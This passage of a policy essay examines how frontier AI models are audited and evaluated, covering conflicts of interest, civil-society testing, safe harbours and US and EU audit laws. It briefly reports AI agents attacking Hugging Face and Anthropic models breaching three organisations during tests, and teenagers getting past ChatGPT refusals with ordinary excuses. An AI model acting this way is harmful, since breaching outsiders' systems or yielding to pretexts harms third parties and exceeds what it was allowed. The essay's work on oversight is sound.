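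Neither study assigned financial ties at random. Companies may hire experts who already believe in their drugs, in which case the tie reflects the expert's opinion rather than causing it. Because the studies counted votes, they also couldn't measure how far a respected member with a conflict persuaded the others during discussion. Still, they give a good reason to look at the type of tie. A researcher who has done small jobs for several AI developers may be a safer member than one who advises only the developer under review.

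### What consumer and civil-society groups notice

Technical auditors usually start with a list of dangerous abilities, while consumer groups start with people who have been harmed or misled. Consumer groups may therefore notice problems that don't require a very capable model. For example, a chatbot that is bad at biology and hacking can still encourage a lonely teenager to depend on it.

In August 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, published a test of ChatGPT called *Fake Friend*. Its researchers opened accounts as 13-year-olds and asked about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. ChatGPT refused some requests but often answered when the researchers said the information was for a friend or a presentation. The group then sent each of 60 prompts to the model 20 times through OpenAI's developer interface and classed 53% of the 1,200 answers as harmful.

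This is good evidence that a teenager could get around the refusals with an ordinary excuse. The 53% figure is less informative about what teenagers experienced, because the researchers chose prompts likely to cause trouble and the developer interface may have lacked protections that the ChatGPT app had. The group also campaigns for stricter regulation, so it had a reason to look for alarming results. Anyone could check those results by repeating the prompts, which is an advantage over a secret test.

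OpenAI now runs its own tests for users under 18. In its report on Astra, it says the model did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories, including self-harm and eating disorders. The tests use difficult examples from real conversations, which no outside group can see. An outside group might still think of an excuse for asking that never appeared in OpenAI's data. Parents and teachers could also say whether an answer OpenAI counts as safe would help a frightened child.

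Stein and colleagues rank civil society, academics and public bodies among the most independent auditors, but warn that such auditors may be less efficient and flexible than private firms. At a 2024 workshop described by Princeton University's Freedom to Tinker blog, Rumman Chowdhury, who then led the non-profit Humane Intelligence, argued for including more kinds of people and objected to a system in which companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves". Victoria Westerhoff, who led Microsoft's internal AI red team, said at the same workshop that her team worked with outside experts on particular harms because testing needs varied perspectives.

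### Taking part in the European code

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, shows that the form of participation matters. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting in 2024 and 2025, while nearly 1,000 participants, from AI companies to universities and civil-society groups, could comment on three drafts and attend meetings. This process was far more open than any developer's release decision.

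But companies had better access to the people who wrote the text. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate lobbying, complained in 2025 that developers had been invited to separate workshops with the experts. Civil-society participants often had to submit questions online and vote for the ones they wanted answered. Reporters Without Borders left the process because it thought the drafts neglected the risk to reliable information.

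The early list of risks that developers of the most advanced models had to assess included large-scale discrimination, but the third draft made it optional. The final code names four risks that they must always consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Some experts also thought other laws could handle discrimination better, so the timing doesn't prove that company lobbying caused the change. But the change shows that offering 1,000 seats is of little use to a group that can't find out why the drafters rejected its proposal. A useful minimum would be equal meeting time and a written answer to each major objection.

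### The limits and interests of outside groups

Few consumer groups have staff who can judge a test of hidden reasoning or an attack on an operating system. They could hire their own experts, as consumer representatives in other fields do, if someone paid for them. Without those experts, they would depend on the developer or the auditors to explain the evidence, and could approve what they hadn't understood.

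Secrecy is a harder problem because a member who sees dangerous biological details must keep them from the public, including the people the group represents. The group could then appear to support a decision whose reasons it can't discuss. One answer is to let cleared specialists read the secret material and give the whole panel a summary of the risk and how uncertain it is. The group could then publish an opinion on the trade-off without revealing the details.

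It is also hard to say whom an organisation represents. A children's charity and a disability group may disagree about a chatbot that some children misuse and some disabled people rely on. The groups with the biggest budgets may not be the ones whose members face the most risk. Fixed terms, open nominations and rotating seats would help, but a panel of a dozen people could not represent everyone.

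Money can compromise these groups as it does evaluators. McCoy and colleagues (2017) examined 104 large American patient-advocacy organisations and found that at least 83% received money from drug, device or biotechnology companies. AI developers have begun to form similar ties. Common Sense Media, which rates AI products for families, announced a partnership with OpenAI in 2024, and in 2026 the two jointly backed a California ballot proposal on children's use of AI. There is no evidence that this changed a rating, but a group with such a tie should still not vote on that company's releases. Consumer Reports offers a better model, since it buys the products it tests and accepts no advertising.

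Groups that take no corporate money have interests too. They need donations and attention, and an alarming report attracts more of both than one with no findings. A panel should therefore ask them for their prompts and methods as well as their conclusions.

### Testing without the developer's permission

An outside group can test a developer's public product without depending on the developer for access. But this may break the terms of service, since a researcher's attempts to get dangerous answers look much like a criminal's. OpenAI says it may restrict or ban accounts that repeatedly try to chain attacks together or get detailed biological help. These rules are a sensible way to deal with attackers, but they would also apply to a careful tester who hadn't asked for permission.

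Some companies have gone further than banning accounts. X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in 2023 over reports about hate speech on its platform, partly because of how the group had collected data. A judge dismissed the case in 2024, concluding that X was trying to punish the group for its speech, and X appealed. A small organisation might decide not to publish if it expected to spend a year in court before a case was dismissed.

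*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposed two protections for good-faith research. Under a legal safe harbour, developers would promise not to sue researchers who followed reasonable rules, such as protecting users' privacy and reporting dangerous flaws before publishing them. Under a technical safe harbour, developers would not suspend these researchers' accounts. To stop developers from protecting only friendly researchers, universities or other trusted bodies could decide who qualifies, or an independent reviewer could hear appeals.

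A promise from a developer would not bind prosecutors or other companies. In 2024, the US Copyright Office declined to recommend a copyright exemption for research on whether AI systems are trustworthy. It thought the main obstacles researchers described, such as account bans, came from companies' terms and not from the copyright rule in question. A law could protect good-faith testers from lawsuits by anyone, but it would need to define good faith narrowly enough that a criminal couldn't claim it after being caught.

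Researchers also need somewhere to report what they find. At the 2024 workshop, Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind explained that software testers have established rules about whom to tell and when, while AI researchers mostly improvise. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard form for reporting flaws, developer disclosure programmes that cover more than security bugs, and a centre that passes reports to everyone affected. Such a centre would help because a trick that works on one company's model often works on others.

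Testing without the developer's permission happens too late to inform a model's first release, and it can't cover internal models. It could still influence the later stages of a staged release if someone were required to read the testers' reports and reply. For example, a child-safety group that found a serious fault in the first month could report it before the developer admitted more users.

### Whether outsiders should have a veto

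One argument for a veto is that decision-makers can ignore advice. OpenAI's leadership may reject its Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, and the FDA approved aducanumab even though nobody on its advisory committee had voted for the drug. A veto would also improve the evidence. SecureBio couldn't insist on its fifth day of testing, let alone the 20 days that AEF-1 mentions. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that developers currently "have all the bargaining power". If a release depended on a panel that refused to vote without proper tests, the developer would have a strong reason to start them earlier.

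Opponents of a veto can argue that blocking a safe release would deprive people of its benefits. A model that finds flaws helps defenders as well as attackers, and a panel that is blamed for disasters but gets no credit for benefits would probably be too cautious. Members of a private panel also don't answer to voters. A veto would give companies more reason to seek influence over the panel's seats, since a developer could fund friendly groups and a competitor could support hostile ones. Stopping a release also doesn't stop internal use. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test that took place before any release.

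How the panel votes makes a large difference. Suppose that five members judge a model independently, and each objects to 60% of dangerous releases and 10% of safe ones. The figures are illustrative:

| Objections needed to block a release | Dangerous releases blocked | Safe releases blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One | 99% | 41% |
| Two | 91% | 8% |
| Three | 68% | 1% |

In the first row, each member has a veto, so a safe release goes ahead only if all five accept it, which has a probability of 0.9⁵, or 59%. Requiring two objections to block a release is a little less safe but avoids most of the mistaken blocks. Real members would read the same evidence and influence each other, so their errors would overlap and a larger panel would help less than calculated here.

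A power to delay releases would probably work better. Two members of a five-person panel could postpone a release for a fixed period, say 30 days, while an evaluator investigated the specific fault they had named. A public authority would then decide and publish its reasons. This would give outsiders enough power to demand proper evidence without letting a private group block a model indefinitely. When considering access beyond the first users, the panel could apply limits the developer had set in advance, as a clinical trial's monitoring board does.

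The roles in the table depend on such an authority existing. Until it does, the developer makes the final decision, and only its board committee has clear power to overrule it.

| Party | What it knows | Its stake | Suitable role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model, its training and its safeguards | Revenue and its lead over competitors | Supply evidence and propose the terms of release |
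| Independent evaluators | How to test models and read internal records | Future access, funding and careers | Check evidence |
| Government institutes | Testing and secret information about threats | Other agencies' wishes and political pressure | Check evidence, including what the public can't see |
| Early-access partners | Their own systems and how the model performs on them | A head start on competitors | Supply evidence, and advise without a vote |
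| Consumer and civil-society groups | Everyday harm and who bears it | Donations, attention and sometimes developers' money | Supply evidence, and advise with a vote if they have no tie to the developer |
| Testers without permission | Faults that nobody asked about | Publicity, and the risk of a ban or lawsuit | Supply evidence between stages of a release |
| Board committee | The developer's full internal reports | The value of the company | Delay or stop a release from inside |
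| Public authority | The law and the interests of people outside the market | Political pressure and its own use of the models | Decide on the most dangerous releases |

OpenAI released Astra 27 days after it first warned that the model might be at the Critical level. A panel could have met twice in that time, but only if the testers had started work in the first week.

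## Laws that require audits and rules for the auditors

Most of the outside evaluations described so far happened because a developer agreed to them. Illinois will soon require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year under the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which its governor signed on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, call this a significant step beyond the similar laws of California and New York.

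In September, California passed two laws about AI auditors, but neither requires developers to hire one. Developers that have signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI have to look for outside evaluators. Six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September. Dashes in the table mark unclear terms.

| | Who must have an audit | Who selects and pays | Main test of independence | Who sees the report | After a bad report |
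|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers, every year from 2028 | The developer | No financial interest in either direction, no pay tied to the result | The public and the state, with redactions | The state can sue for up to $1 million, or $3 million for a later violation |
| California SB 813 | Nobody | Usually the company under review | No operational or management dependence | No duty to publish | No set consequence |
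| California AB 1405 | Nobody, but auditors must register from 2029 | Usually the company under review | No interest likely to impair judgement, no auditing of one's own work | The company under review | No set consequence |
| EU code | Signatories with the most advanced models, with exceptions | The developer | Freedom from the developer's control | The EU's AI Office | The developer must reconsider the risk, and the EU can order changes or impose a fine |
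| White House Accord | The six signatories | The company, in practice | – | – | No legal penalty |

### What an Illinois auditor checks

The Illinois law covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. From 1 January 2028, each must publish a safety framework on ten subjects, such as how the company recognises dangerous abilities and manages the risks of using models internally. The framework deals with catastrophic risks, which could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

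The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to report whether the developer has substantially complied with these rules, which include following its own framework. A developer could therefore pass the audit by following a weak framework. For example, if the framework called for two days of biological testing, the auditor would check that the testing took place but wouldn't have to say whether two days were enough.

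The developer can't make the auditor's pay depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The Act doesn't define "financial interest". The term clearly covers shares, but a court might have to decide whether it covers the income of a firm such as Accenture, which earns money from installing a developer's models for other companies. For individual members of the audit team, the Act requires only that the report disclose their conflicts.

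A developer that dislikes one year's report can also hire someone else for the next. US rules require a listed company that changes auditors to announce the change and describe any recent disagreements with the old auditor. Illinois could require the same from AI developers.

Auditors get fairly good access. The developer must show them everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of its published documents, though it can require them to read the material on its premises and restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send that copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. It must describe and justify its redactions as far as it can without revealing the information they protect. OpenAI had no duty to explain its redactions when it redacted the summary of its monitoring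 pilot in the summer of 2026.

The Act is less clear about whether officials can see what the developer removed. They can ask for the report, but the Act allows the same redactions in the copy they receive. Another clause exempts unredacted audit reports held by officials from public-records requests, so legislators evidently thought officials might sometimes have one. If officials had a firm right to the full report, they could check whether the developer redacted something to protect a secret or to avoid embarrassment.

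A bad report doesn't stop a release, but it may give the attorney general evidence that the developer broke its own framework, which violates the Act. Only the attorney general can sue under the Act. The maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company the Act covers, so bad publicity may worry a developer more than the fine.

The Act also doesn't protect safety staff who report problems to the auditor. It stops a developer from punishing them only when they report a serious danger or a violation to state or federal authorities, or to certain people inside the company. An employee who told the auditor about a missing test might have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which offers little reassurance after OpenAI's dismissals in October.

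### California regulates the auditors

SB 813 requires California's Government Operations Agency to publish criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating AI auditors as independent verification organisations (IVOs). The agency must consider an applicant's technical expertise, how it handles conflicts of interest, and its freedom from control by the companies it assesses. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) lets an IVO accept payment from those companies at reasonable market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result.

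The agency must also write procedures for suspending an IVO or ending its designation. Grounds to consider include misleading reports, conflicts that impair independence, poor records and lapses in cybersecurity. Each IVO will report every year on its methods and on funding changes that affect its independence, but it doesn't have to include its audits. These reports could reveal that an IVO had started to depend on one developer.

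Developers will help write the criteria. The working groups that advise the agency must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. The engineers will know which tests are practical. Including competitors may help a little, since one company can object to a rule that suits only another, but all the companies would benefit from cheap audits and criteria that are easy to meet.

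If someone sues claiming that an AI model harmed them, the court can consider that an audit took place under the standards identified through SB 813, but can't treat this as conclusive. This gives developers a reason to hire an auditor without protecting those whose auditor missed something obvious.

The second law, AB 1405, deals with auditors' conduct. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or carry out an audit of the internal controls that an AI company needs to comply with California law unless they have registered with the state. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) has several rules aimed at conflicts:

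- Auditors can't take on a company if a financial, business or employment tie would reasonably be expected to impair their judgement. A reasonable audit fee doesn't count as such a tie by itself.
- They can't evaluate systems that they materially designed or operated for the company.
- Nobody may work on an audit of a company that employed them, in the previous 12 months, in a role with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.
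- Nobody may look for a job with the company while taking part in its audit.

The rule against auditing one's own work would stop Goodfire, for example, from carrying out a registered audit of a training run it had helped OpenAI debug. The rule on jobs is weaker than in an earlier version of the bill, which would have made auditors wait 12 months after an audit before accepting a job with the client. The final law lets them apply the day after they finish. Credit rating analysts inflated the ratings of their future employers before they moved, so the 12-month wait would have been worth keeping.

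Under AB 1405, the auditor has to describe anything she couldn't assess and any important gaps in her access. That would be very useful to an outside reader, but she doesn't have to give the report to anyone except the company. The company has to publish it only if another law or a contract requires it.

### Voluntary commitments in Europe and Washington

The safety chapter of the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) commits signatories to testing their most advanced models and arranging outside evaluations of them. The outside evaluators need expertise in the risk they are testing, proper information security and a willingness to protect commercial secrets.

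A developer can go without independent evaluators in two situations. The first is when the model is about as safe as, or safer than, one the developer has already assessed under the code. The second is when the developer has searched early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and still found nobody qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception is sensible while evaluators are scarce, but a developer could qualify for it more easily by offering terms that good evaluators would refuse.

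The developer sends its safety report to the Commission's AI Office. The report includes the outside evaluators' reports where confidentiality allows, and explains why the developer chose those evaluators or why it used none. The public may get only a summary. The code also asks signatories to give some outside researchers free access after release and not to retaliate against those who test in good faith. Researchers have proposed similar safe harbours in the United States.

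The European Commission has stronger enforcement powers than Illinois does. Since August 2026, it has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined up to €300 million. The Commission can also order developers to reduce a risk or withdraw a model. It can appoint its own independent experts to evaluate a model, so the developer doesn't always choose who examines it. How much this helps will depend on how often the Commission uses the power.

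The White House Accord has nothing comparable. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it, and the Associated Press reports that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. President Trump called it "morally binding", but NDTV Profit notes that the companies' commitments are voluntary and not legally enforceable. Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord. An overseer could question companies in public, which may help, but couldn't fine them for ignoring the questions. If OpenAI's November assessments satisfy the accord, it also lets developers choose their own evaluators.

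### The federal bill and New York's law in December 2026

Congress may replace some of these rules with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July 2026. According to Amuse on X's commentary *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, the bill would create two kinds of outside review. Large developers would have a yearly audit of whether they followed their own framework, much as in Illinois. Very large developers would also have to hire a licensed IVO to judge whether the framework was good enough to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. A developer would count as very large if it had revenue above $5 billion and had spent at least $10 billion on AI development in the past three years.

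The IVO's job would fill the biggest gap in the Illinois law, but it is much harder than auditing facts such as a date in a log. The IVO would have to judge whether a framework makes a catastrophe unlikely enough, and evaluators can honestly disagree about how unlikely is enough.

Developers that break the bill's transparency and reporting rules could be fined up to $1 million per violation per day, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). A violation that lasted a month could therefore cost $30 million, which would be harder to treat as a business expense than a single fine in Illinois.

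The bill had not become law by the beginning of December. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and thought the bill could be part of a package ready for a floor vote in December. On 19 November, however, Trahan released an outline of a revised version. As of 1 December, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. If the bill hasn't passed by the time a new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, it will have to be reintroduced.

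One of her changes would determine what happens to the Illinois audits. The original bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in areas that include third-party audits. The revision would override only weaker state laws, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) explains. Technology companies want one national standard because following different state rules is expensive. That is a fair complaint, but a national standard that states could not strengthen would have to be right the first time.

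Trahan's revision would also let federal officials order a developer to correct inadequate safeguards, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). This power may matter more than the details of the audit, because an auditor can report the same fault every year without the developer fixing it. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, says in Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools".

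A competing bill, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler's American AI Security Act, would rely on government reviewers. The National Security Agency would have 30 days, which could be extended by another 30, to examine a powerful model before release, and the developer would generally have to follow its recommendations. Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace this review, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. If the agency missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. This prevents government delays from blocking a release indefinitely, but it makes the quality of the review depend on the agency's staffing.

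The new Congress has Democratic majorities, but Trump can still veto its bills. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a panel whose speakers doubted that there would be a comprehensive federal law soon. One of them, Utah lawmaker Doug Fiefia, said his state was considering whether to require audits and how to prevent conflicts of interest when companies choose and pay their own auditors.

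New York's RAISE Act is already law and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq. It requires developers to disclose their safety practices and report incidents, and it sets up an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists the compulsory audit among Illinois's additions to the approach it shares with New York and California. The New York office will therefore have no auditor's report to compare with developers' own reports unless a developer volunteers one.

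### Licensed verifiers and regulatory markets

The idea behind IVOs comes largely from Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar who calls it "regulatory markets". She set it out in a 2019 paper with Jack Clark, who was then at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic. In their scheme, the government decides what outcome it wants, such as a very low risk that a model helps someone make a biological weapon. It then licenses private regulators that can show they know how to achieve that outcome. Every developer must buy oversight from one of them. The regulators compete by finding cheaper or better ways to check developers, and the government revokes the licence of any that fail to deliver the outcome.

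This approach is attractive because the government doesn't have to write technical rules that are out of date before they take effect. If somebody invents a better test for deceptive behaviour, a verifier can start using it the next week. Dean Ball has proposed a version that he compares to bank supervision, and the non-profit Fathom has turned it into model legislation.

Governments have so far adopted only parts of Hadfield's scheme. California will designate IVOs but won't require anyone to use them. Connecticut passed a law in the spring of 2026 for a pilot with up to five IVOs. An IVO's approval would help a company in court but wouldn't fully protect it. Only the FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire an IVO, as Hadfield's scheme does.

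*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, from the legal research organisation the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), objects that developers would usually choose and pay the IVOs that certify them. An IVO that demanded expensive safeguards could lose clients to one that didn't, so competition would reward leniency, as it may have done among credit rating agencies when Fitch grew. A pooled fund, rather than the developer, could pay the IVO, but the licensing proposals that LawAI criticises don't require one.

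Fathom (2026) answers that the government could revoke a verifier's licence if its work didn't hold up in practice. This reply has some force, because a verifier that loses its licence loses every client at once. In the condition c × L > V, revocation makes L, the loss from being caught, large. Suppose a licence is worth $50 million in future profits (L), and an honest report would cost the verifier a client worth $5 million (V). Honesty is then more profitable if c, the chance of discovery, is above 10%.

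Getting c above 10% is hard because a lenient certificate for a risk of one in a thousand will probably look fine for years. If the government waits for a disaster before it examines a verifier's work, c will be tiny and the verifier can keep the clients it treats leniently. If officials repeated a quarter of all audits and noticed leniency half the time, c would be 12.5%, just above the 10% needed in this example. In Gujarat, where there were no such checks, the threat of losing a licence didn't stop auditors from inventing readings.

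A regulator may also hesitate to use its power if there are only a few verifiers. Closing one of Connecticut's five verifiers could leave its clients with nobody to certify them if the other four lack the right specialists. The FRONTIER Act would have the Government Accountability Office study the market every year for capacity, barriers to entry and independence. That is a good idea, but it wouldn't increase the supply of biosecurity experts in time for the next release.

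### Compulsory insurance

LawAI would rather require developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer that underestimates a danger may have to pay for the damage, which a certifier normally doesn't, so it has reason to inspect the developer, charge more for a risky model or refuse to cover it. The insurer could hire METR or a security firm to do the technical work, and the evaluator would then be working for a company that wants to hear about the faults.

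This improves the incentives even though the developer still chooses the insurer. A lenient insurer can win business with low premiums, but it will lose money if the claims come in. The approach looks promising for harms that happen often enough to measure, such as agents deleting customers' files, because insurers would soon learn which developers caused the most damage.

Rare catastrophes are much harder to price. Suppose one insurer thinks a model has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $10 billion in damage, and another thinks the chance is 1%. Before costs and profit, the fair yearly premium is $10 million for the first and $100 million for the second. The first insurer gets the customers because it charges less, and it may keep them for a long time before anyone can tell whose estimate is right. Even 20 years without such an event would be weak evidence, because the chance of that is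 98% (0.999²⁰) if the first insurer is right and 82% (0.99²⁰) if the second is.

An insurer also cares only about the part of the damage it would pay for. If the policy covers $1 billion and an accident costs $10 billion, the other $9 billion falls on someone else. Raising the limit helps until the insurer runs out of capital and goes bankrupt, and then victims still don't get paid. One flaw in a widely used model could also cause thousands of claims on the same day, whereas insurers prefer risks that are unlikely to produce many claims at once.

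American nuclear operators buy a first layer of private insurance, then share the cost of a larger accident among themselves, and the law caps their total liability. A similar arrangement would give AI developers a reason to worry about each other's safety. But it would leave the public with the losses above the cap, so someone would still need to check whether the worst accidents are unlikely enough.

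Insurance also depends on liability, so an insurer has little reason to be strict about harms that victims can't trace to the developer. Compulsory insurance probably works best as an addition to audits. The insurer could use the auditor's findings to set its price. An unexpectedly low premium or a refusal to insure would also give the public information that a redacted audit report might omit.

### Who checks the auditor

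None of the laws passed so far creates an inspector for AI auditors like the PCAOB in accounting. Illinois requires the lead auditor to sign the report and describe the methods used, but its penalties apply to developers. California's AB 1405 will let anyone report a registered auditor for misconduct. A state agency may then investigate, refer the case to the attorney general, or remove the auditor from the registry after giving notice and a chance to fix the problem. The law also forbids audit firms from retaliating against employees who report them. That protection could matter a great deal if outsiders never see the audit files.

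Complaints are a weak substitute for inspection because the auditor and the client know the most about a lenient audit, and both may be happy with it. An inspector would also need agreed standards, which AI audits still lack. Matt Schruers heads a technology trade group whose members would benefit from delay, but he made a fair point at the December panel that lawmakers first have to define what an AI audit measures and against which standards.

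Honest auditors can also make mistakes. In 2026, Anthropic's models reached the systems of real companies during tests run with Irregular, the security contractor that also tested Astra for OpenAI. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that three Anthropic models breached three organisations in misconfigured evaluations, some as far back as April. Anthropic disclosed the incidents on 30 July, at least three months after the earliest one.

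It is reasonable to hold both Irregular and Anthropic responsible. Irregular was the contractor on tests that should not have been able to reach outsiders, and the three organisations they reached had not agreed to take part. Anthropic supplied the models and used Irregular for its own evaluations, so it had a duty to make sure the tests were safe. Anthropic took on most of the burden in public by announcing the breaches and later halting external cyber evaluations.

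The mistake doesn't show that Irregular was biased, or that its measurements of other models were wrong. A ban on shares or a flat fee would not have prevented the mistake, but having someone who hadn't built the test set-up check it before the first run might have helped.

The new laws would only partly cover a case like this. Under SB 813, California would have to consider cybersecurity lapses when it decides whether to suspend an IVO, but this wouldn't affect a firm that never applies to become one. AB 1405 covers audits of a company's internal controls, and a test of a model's hacking ability probably isn't such an audit. In Illinois, a developer must report certain critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 if lives are in danger. Most of these incidents involve death, injury or catastrophic damage, so a breach of three companies' computers might not qualify.

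The AI Kill Switch Act proposed in Congress has a similar gap. It would require companies to report serious incidents within 15 days, but only those that happen outside structured testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The attack on Hugging Face also began inside a test. A better rule would require both the developer and the evaluator to tell the affected organisation as soon as either learns that a test has reached it, and to report the incident to a regulator that can inspect both their records.
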